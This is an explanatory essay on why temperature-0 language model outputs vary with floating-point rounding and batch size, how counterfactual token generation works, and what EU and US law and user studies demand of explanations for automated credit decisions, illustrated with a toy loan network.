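At temperature 0 there is no random draw to record, so the same prompt should always give the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the result of a sum may therefore depend on the order in which the numbers are added.

We can see this in the loan network if we round every result to three significant digits. An applicant at (0.751, 0.751, 0) has a true score of 0.008, just enough for approval. If the computer first adds income and savings, it gets 1.502, which rounds to 1.50. Subtracting 1 leaves h1 at 0.50, so the score is 0 and the bank refuses. If the computer first subtracts 1 from savings, which is equivalent in ordinary algebra, it gets −0.249, and adding income gives 0.502. Four times that is 2.008, which rounds to 2.01, so the score is 0.01 and the bank approves.

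Real computers keep more digits than this, but some language models run in a format called BF16, which keeps only between two and three, and they add thousands of numbers at each step. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example of how much the order of addition can matter. Adding the same eight numbers 10,000 times, shuffled each time, produced 102 different totals, although the true total is 0.

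Graphics processors do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly not why the order of a model's calculations changes from one run to the next, though many people think it is. A language model's usual calculations don't depend on which part of the processor finishes first, and repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same result each time.

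The main cause is how busy the server is. The server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the program splits up each sum. When more people are using the server, the program adds the same numbers in a different order and may reach slightly different scores.

To measure the effect, the lab gave Alibaba's language model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other 8 in "New York City". When the lab replaced the calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were the same.

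So the server's output follows exactly from its inputs, but those inputs include the requests other people were making at the time. An exact explanation of the eight unusual texts would have to include those requests, which no company is likely to disclose. A user can still learn that the two phrases must have been nearly tied for some reason inside the model, and this part of the explanation applies to all 1,000 texts.

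Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, studied the same problem across different hardware. They ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of processor, two or four processors at a time, and three batch sizes. In BF16, one reasoning model gave different texts across set-ups for over 90% of the problems in a mathematics set. In FP32, a format with about seven digits, the texts differed for 2.2%. On a set of 30 competition problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy across set-ups in BF16 was about 9 percentage points, or roughly three problems, and its answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens.

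In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%. The second run therefore produced "have", by a hundredth of a percentage point, and everything after that word could differ. Such near-ties are more likely to occur in longer answers. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a text of 5,000 tokens would be more than 99% likely to change somewhere.

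Extra digits reduce the problem but can't remove it. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million points in generated text. About 1% of the gaps were below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was below 0.001. The share of words at risk shrinks in proportion to the rounding error, so each extra digit cuts the number of changes to about a tenth. In their tests of three models on three types of processor, between 31% and 100% of problems had different answers on at least two types. When they used a single type of processor and changed only the mix of requests in a batch, 6% to 25% of the comparisons differed in ten of twelve tests, and none differed in the other two.

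They also found that inputs that seem identical can easily differ. The standard template for one of the models inserts today's date into the prompt. When their tests ran over two days, the change of date alone made up to 37.6% of the answers differ in a comparison that otherwise showed no differences.

Rounding also affects the exact explanations from earlier sections, most of which don't account for it. This omission does no harm when a decision has a wide margin. For example, with income and savings at 1, the score is at least 2 whatever the guarantor's value, so no plausible rounding error would change the approval. But the statement that the bank approves everyone with x1 + x2 above 1.5 is false for the applicant at (0.751, 0.751, 0) if the computer adds in the wrong order.

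### The cost of repeatable outputs

Making outputs repeatable takes extra time, because a program that always adds in the same order can't choose the quickest order for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed a smaller model on 1,000 requests. The usual software took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved one took 42. The lab had put little effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, added a repeatable mode based on the lab's work.

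The lab's method can also slow down requests that don't need repeatability. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), it slowed a batch of 11 simultaneous requests by 56%, though only one of them needed a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* proposes running the fast calculation, checking it from time to time against a repeatable one, and going back whenever they disagree. This slows only the requests that need repeatability. But according to *CoRun* (2026), which pads batches to a fixed shape instead, this checking becomes slower than the lab's method when every request needs repeatability.

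These methods fix the order of addition on one type of processor, but a different type may still give different results. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for comparisons across hardware, although it doubles the memory and time that a model needs. To reduce the memory, they store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to FP32 just before each calculation. Cooper and colleagues use the same order for the main calculations on every type of processor. Their version ran between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as Yuan's, and its answers matched across all three types of processor in eleven of twelve tests. In the twelfth, the answer to one problem out of more than a thousand differed because of an exact tie and an attention step whose order they had not fixed.

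A bank or hospital that must account for individual decisions would need to store the prompt, model version, seed and settings, and run the model in a repeatable mode. This seems a moderate burden, and it would let the institution reproduce any output later, which is necessary for testing explanations of that output.

### Changing the prompt but not the draws

Researchers often test explanations by changing a prompt and checking whether the output changes. When the output is drawn by chance, it may change just because of a new draw. One solution is to run both prompts many times and compare how often each answer appears. This shows the average effect of the change, but it doesn't show what would have happened in one particular case.

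To answer that question, we can keep the random numbers and change only the prompt. Ivi Chatzi and colleagues developed this idea in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024). In their example, a model writes a story about Captain Lyra, and they ask how the story would have gone if the model had called her Captain Maeve. They replace the name, then have the model write the rest again with the same random numbers. They tried this on two models with about 8 billion parameters each. They also used it to look for bias by changing one detail about an invented person and seeing what else changed.

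The Gumbel-Max method draws a separate number u for every word in the vocabulary, adds −ln(−ln u) to that word's score, and picks the word with the highest total. Each word's chance of being picked is exactly its softmax probability.

We can try it on the applicant (1,1,0), whose scores are 2 for approval and 0 for refusal. If the draws are 0.30 for approval and 0.90 for refusal, the amounts to add are −0.19 and 2.25. The totals are 1.81 and 2.25, so the bank refuses. With a guarantor, the approval score would be 6 and its total 5.81, so the bank would have approved with the same draws. Without knowing the draws, we can still calculate that a guarantor would have changed the decision for about 98% of refused applicants with these scores.

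The single-draw rule also gives 98% here. With more than two possible words, though, samplers can give different answers even when their probabilities are the same. Suppose a model continues "On a cold morning she ordered" with tea (50%), coffee (30%) or juice (20%), and that changing "cold" to "hot" changes the probabilities to 20%, 30% and 50%. If the model wrote "coffee" for the cold morning, the word it would have written for the hot one depends on the sampler.

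If the program assigns the words their stretches in the order tea, coffee, juice, the draw must have been between 0.5 and 0.8, and on a hot morning any draw in that range gives juice. If it assigns them alphabetically, the draw must have been below 0.3, which gives coffee again. Gumbel-Max gives coffee 77% of the time and juice the rest. For every prompt, all these programs have the same output probabilities, so we could not determine which answer is right by testing them from outside.

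Gumbel-Max switches from the word the model wrote to another word only if the change in the prompt made the other word more likely relative to the first. The single-draw rule doesn't guarantee this. The property is sensible, which is a reason to build a sampler with Gumbel-Max, but it doesn't show that an existing program uses Gumbel-Max. The answer about the hot morning is an exact fact about a program that used Gumbel-Max and kept its random numbers, but if the text came from another sampler, the same calculation describes what a different program would have done.

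Long texts are harder to compare, even when we know the sampler. If each random number belongs to a position in the text, and the new version of a sentence is one token longer than the old one, every later word gets a number that originally went with a different place in the story. The rest of Captain Maeve's adventure may then differ from Captain Lyra's for reasons unrelated to her name. Holding the draws fixed still determines what the program would have written, but it no longer isolates the effect of the change.

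## What courts and users need from an explanation

A bank that stores its inputs, settings and random draws can reproduce any decision it has made. The law partly determines how much of this the bank must tell a person it refused. Lawmakers and judges have had to decide what makes an explanation good enough for a customer, and psychologists and computer scientists have tested what people do with the explanations they get. These legal decisions and test results are evidence on whether an explanation's adequacy depends on its audience.

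### A refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency sent CK a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. But this information showed that she had a very good credit standing, so it could not explain the refusal.

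A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency had to tell CK about her score. The expert listed the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Together, these disclosures are close to the full deduction that Hempel's model requires, with evidence for its premises.

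The CJEU set a different standard, under which CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court derived this standard from the purpose of the right, which is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it. They can't do either effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

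The ruling therefore rejects the exact explanation that Erasmus and colleagues say is always available, at least as something to send to a customer. The words "actually applied" still require the explanation to be true of the procedure that produced the result. The Court also said that if the Vienna court confirms that the result the agency sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the agency must explain why.

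The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it legally sufficient to tell CK how far her data would have had to differ to change the result. For the applicant whom the loan network refuses at (0.7, 0.7, 0), a short and exactly true answer of this kind could be that savings above 0.8 would have been enough.

An approximation could easily get this wrong. Suppose the bank fits a LIME surrogate around the same applicant, switching income and savings off in every combination and weighting all the variants equally. The result is 1.14x1 + 1.14x2 − 2.4, which correctly gives a refusal. But it implies that even the highest possible savings would not have been enough, and it gives the guarantor no weight because the applicant has none for LIME to switch off. An applicant who believed this explanation would give up, although either more savings or a guarantor would have won approval.

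The Court did not discuss surrogates, but it seems safe to infer that this explanation would fail, because the surrogate describes a procedure that the bank never applied. The bank also has little need for a surrogate, because it can find every savings figure that changes the decision by running the network once for each amount the form allows. The same method works for single tokens in a prompt, but exact answers about combinations of features are harder to get.

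The agency had also cited trade secrets as a reason to say no more. The CJEU ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal its secrets must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austria's general rule against access in such cases is incompatible with the GDPR. One decision may therefore need a short explanation for the customer and a much fuller one for a judge. This supports the view that adequacy depends on the audience, but only in length and form, since both explanations have to describe the same procedure.

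### Article 86 of the AI Act

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that someone makes with the help of an AI system. The organisation that used the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

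In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) confirm that credit scoring is on the list, except for systems that detect financial fraud. They think Article 86 reaches further than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because it covers, in principle, any use of a system's output that could substantially influence the result, even if a bank employee makes the final decision.

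The date when the Article 86 right takes effect is open to dispute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change Article 86. But under the Omnibus, the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Wendehorst and Dorffner, who wrote before the amendment, argue that Article 86 does not apply to a system that those rules exempt. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can claim the right until the rules apply.

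Under the European Union's amended text, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that installs its network before that date and leaves it unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86, though it would still owe one under the GDPR for fully automated decisions. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

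The article requires explanations to be intelligible but not complete, since it asks only for the "main elements". It doesn't mention truth, but the Act's preamble says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, which a false one would do badly. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by a European consumer group, likewise says that explanations under Article 86 must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. Even so, the article's wording allows more approximation than the ruling on CK does. For example, "Income was the main element" could fairly describe the loan network's behaviour even if it came from a surrogate with the wrong numbers.

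### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must state the specific and principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, applied this rule to complex models in *Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that the reasons must be accurate, and that a lender can't defend itself by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand.

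A note to the circular covers methods that explain a model after it is built, such as LIME and SHAP. It says that these explanations approximate the model and that lenders who rely on them must still be able to validate their accuracy. The CFPB therefore allowed lenders to use approximate methods, provided the reasons they gave were accurate.

The loan network illustrates this distinction. The equal-weight surrogate from earlier, 4x1 + 2x2 + 2x3 − 4, can't describe the refusal at (0.7, 0.7, 0), because it approves that applicant. But the bank could use it only to look for the principal reason, by calculating how much the score would rise if each feature in turn had its top value. The surrogate gives 2 points for a guarantor, 1.2 for income and 0.6 for savings. The bank then runs the network with the same changes and finds rises of 2.8, 1.2 and 1.2. The surrogate correctly ranks the missing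 guarantor first, but it puts income ahead of savings when the two are tied. The bank can now truthfully say that, by its chosen measure, the principal reason was the lack of a guarantor, because it has checked this on the network itself.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. The law firm Krieg DeVault, which lists them, reports the agency's general grounds, which were that guidance going beyond statutes and regulations is unlawful and that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden on companies. The withdrawal removed the agency's official reading of how the law applies to algorithms, including its clear statement that approximate methods need validation. It did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific reasons.

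| Rule | Truth | Completeness | Intelligibility | Could an approximation satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the EU's top court reads it | Yes, of the procedure "actually applied" | No, only relevant information | Yes | Probably not as an account of the procedure |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Implied by its purpose | No, only the "main elements" | Yes | Perhaps, if it gets the main elements right |
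| US credit law, as the 2022 circular read it | Yes, reasons must be accurate | No, only the principal reasons | Reasons must be specific | As a method, if the lender validates the result |

None of these rules demands completeness, and none says that a false explanation is acceptable because it is easier to read.

### What people do with explanations

Lawmakers assume that a short, clear explanation helps people. In the best-known test of this idea, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of flats with the help of a model. Everyone received the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Participants first guessed what the model would predict for a flat, then saw its prediction and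 gave their own estimate of the price.

People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing the model's predictions, but they did not follow those predictions more closely than the other groups did. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its formula were worse at noticing and correcting it than people who could not. The researchers suspected information overload. The numbers in a visible formula may have drawn participants' attention away from what was odd about the flat.

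By Páez's test of successful use, the participants with the short formula understood the model better for the task of predicting its outputs, but no better, or worse, for the task of catching its mistakes. A customer who wants to contest a refusal has a task more like the second.

Hase and Bansal, in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), tested whether several kinds of explanation helped people predict a model's output. LIME, an approximate method, helped with tabular data, so an explanation can be useful without being exact. But participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, so a company that chose explanations by asking customers which they liked could choose unhelpful ones.

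In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged better when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's own confidence, which gave people more accurate information about how far to trust each answer.

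In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

The alternative that an explanation compares the AI's choice with also matters, as van Fraassen's account would suggest. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Some participants read explanations that only justified the AI's choice, while others read why that choice was better than the one a person would probably have made. The second group became better at making such decisions on their own, and their decisions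 with the AI's help were no less accurate. This is the most direct experimental support for fitting explanations to an audience, which here meant choosing the right comparison.

Explanations in general may do little to improve decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, and whether the AI explained its output made no clear difference. Because the tasks varied so much, the average may hide explanations that work well, but it gives no reason to assume that a legally adequate explanation will lead to better decisions.

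### Selection without error

The evidence that people cope badly with too much information doesn't show that they need approximate explanations. In the experiment on flat prices, the formula with two features was easier to use than the one with eight, but just as exact, because it was the model's entire calculation. LIME's success with tables of data shows that people can benefit from an explanation that contains errors, but not that the errors helped. The benefit may have come from seeing a few important features, which an exact statement could also have named.

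An experiment to show that people need error would have to compare true and approximate explanations of the same length. With the loan network, one group could learn that applicants without a guarantor need income and savings that add up to more than 1.5. A second group could see the equal-weight surrogate, and a third all four exact formulas. Everyone would then predict the bank's decisions on new applicants and advise applicants it had refused. If the first group did best, people would need selection. If the second group did best even on cases that the first group's statement covers, the error itself would seem to help, perhaps by giving people one simple formula to apply everywhere.

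The participants should include people with something at stake. Nobody in the experiments described here was contesting a decision about their own loan or phone contract, which the European rules are meant to make possible. Someone in CK's position may read the explanation more carefully than a paid participant, and may have a lawyer's help.

Even if selection were clearly the better approach, it would still require a short true statement to select. The loan network has many of them. For a large network, a bank can usually find one about a single feature by running the network again, but that statement may leave out the combination of features that mattered most. The bank would then have to choose between a true answer to a narrower question and an approximate answer to the customer's question.
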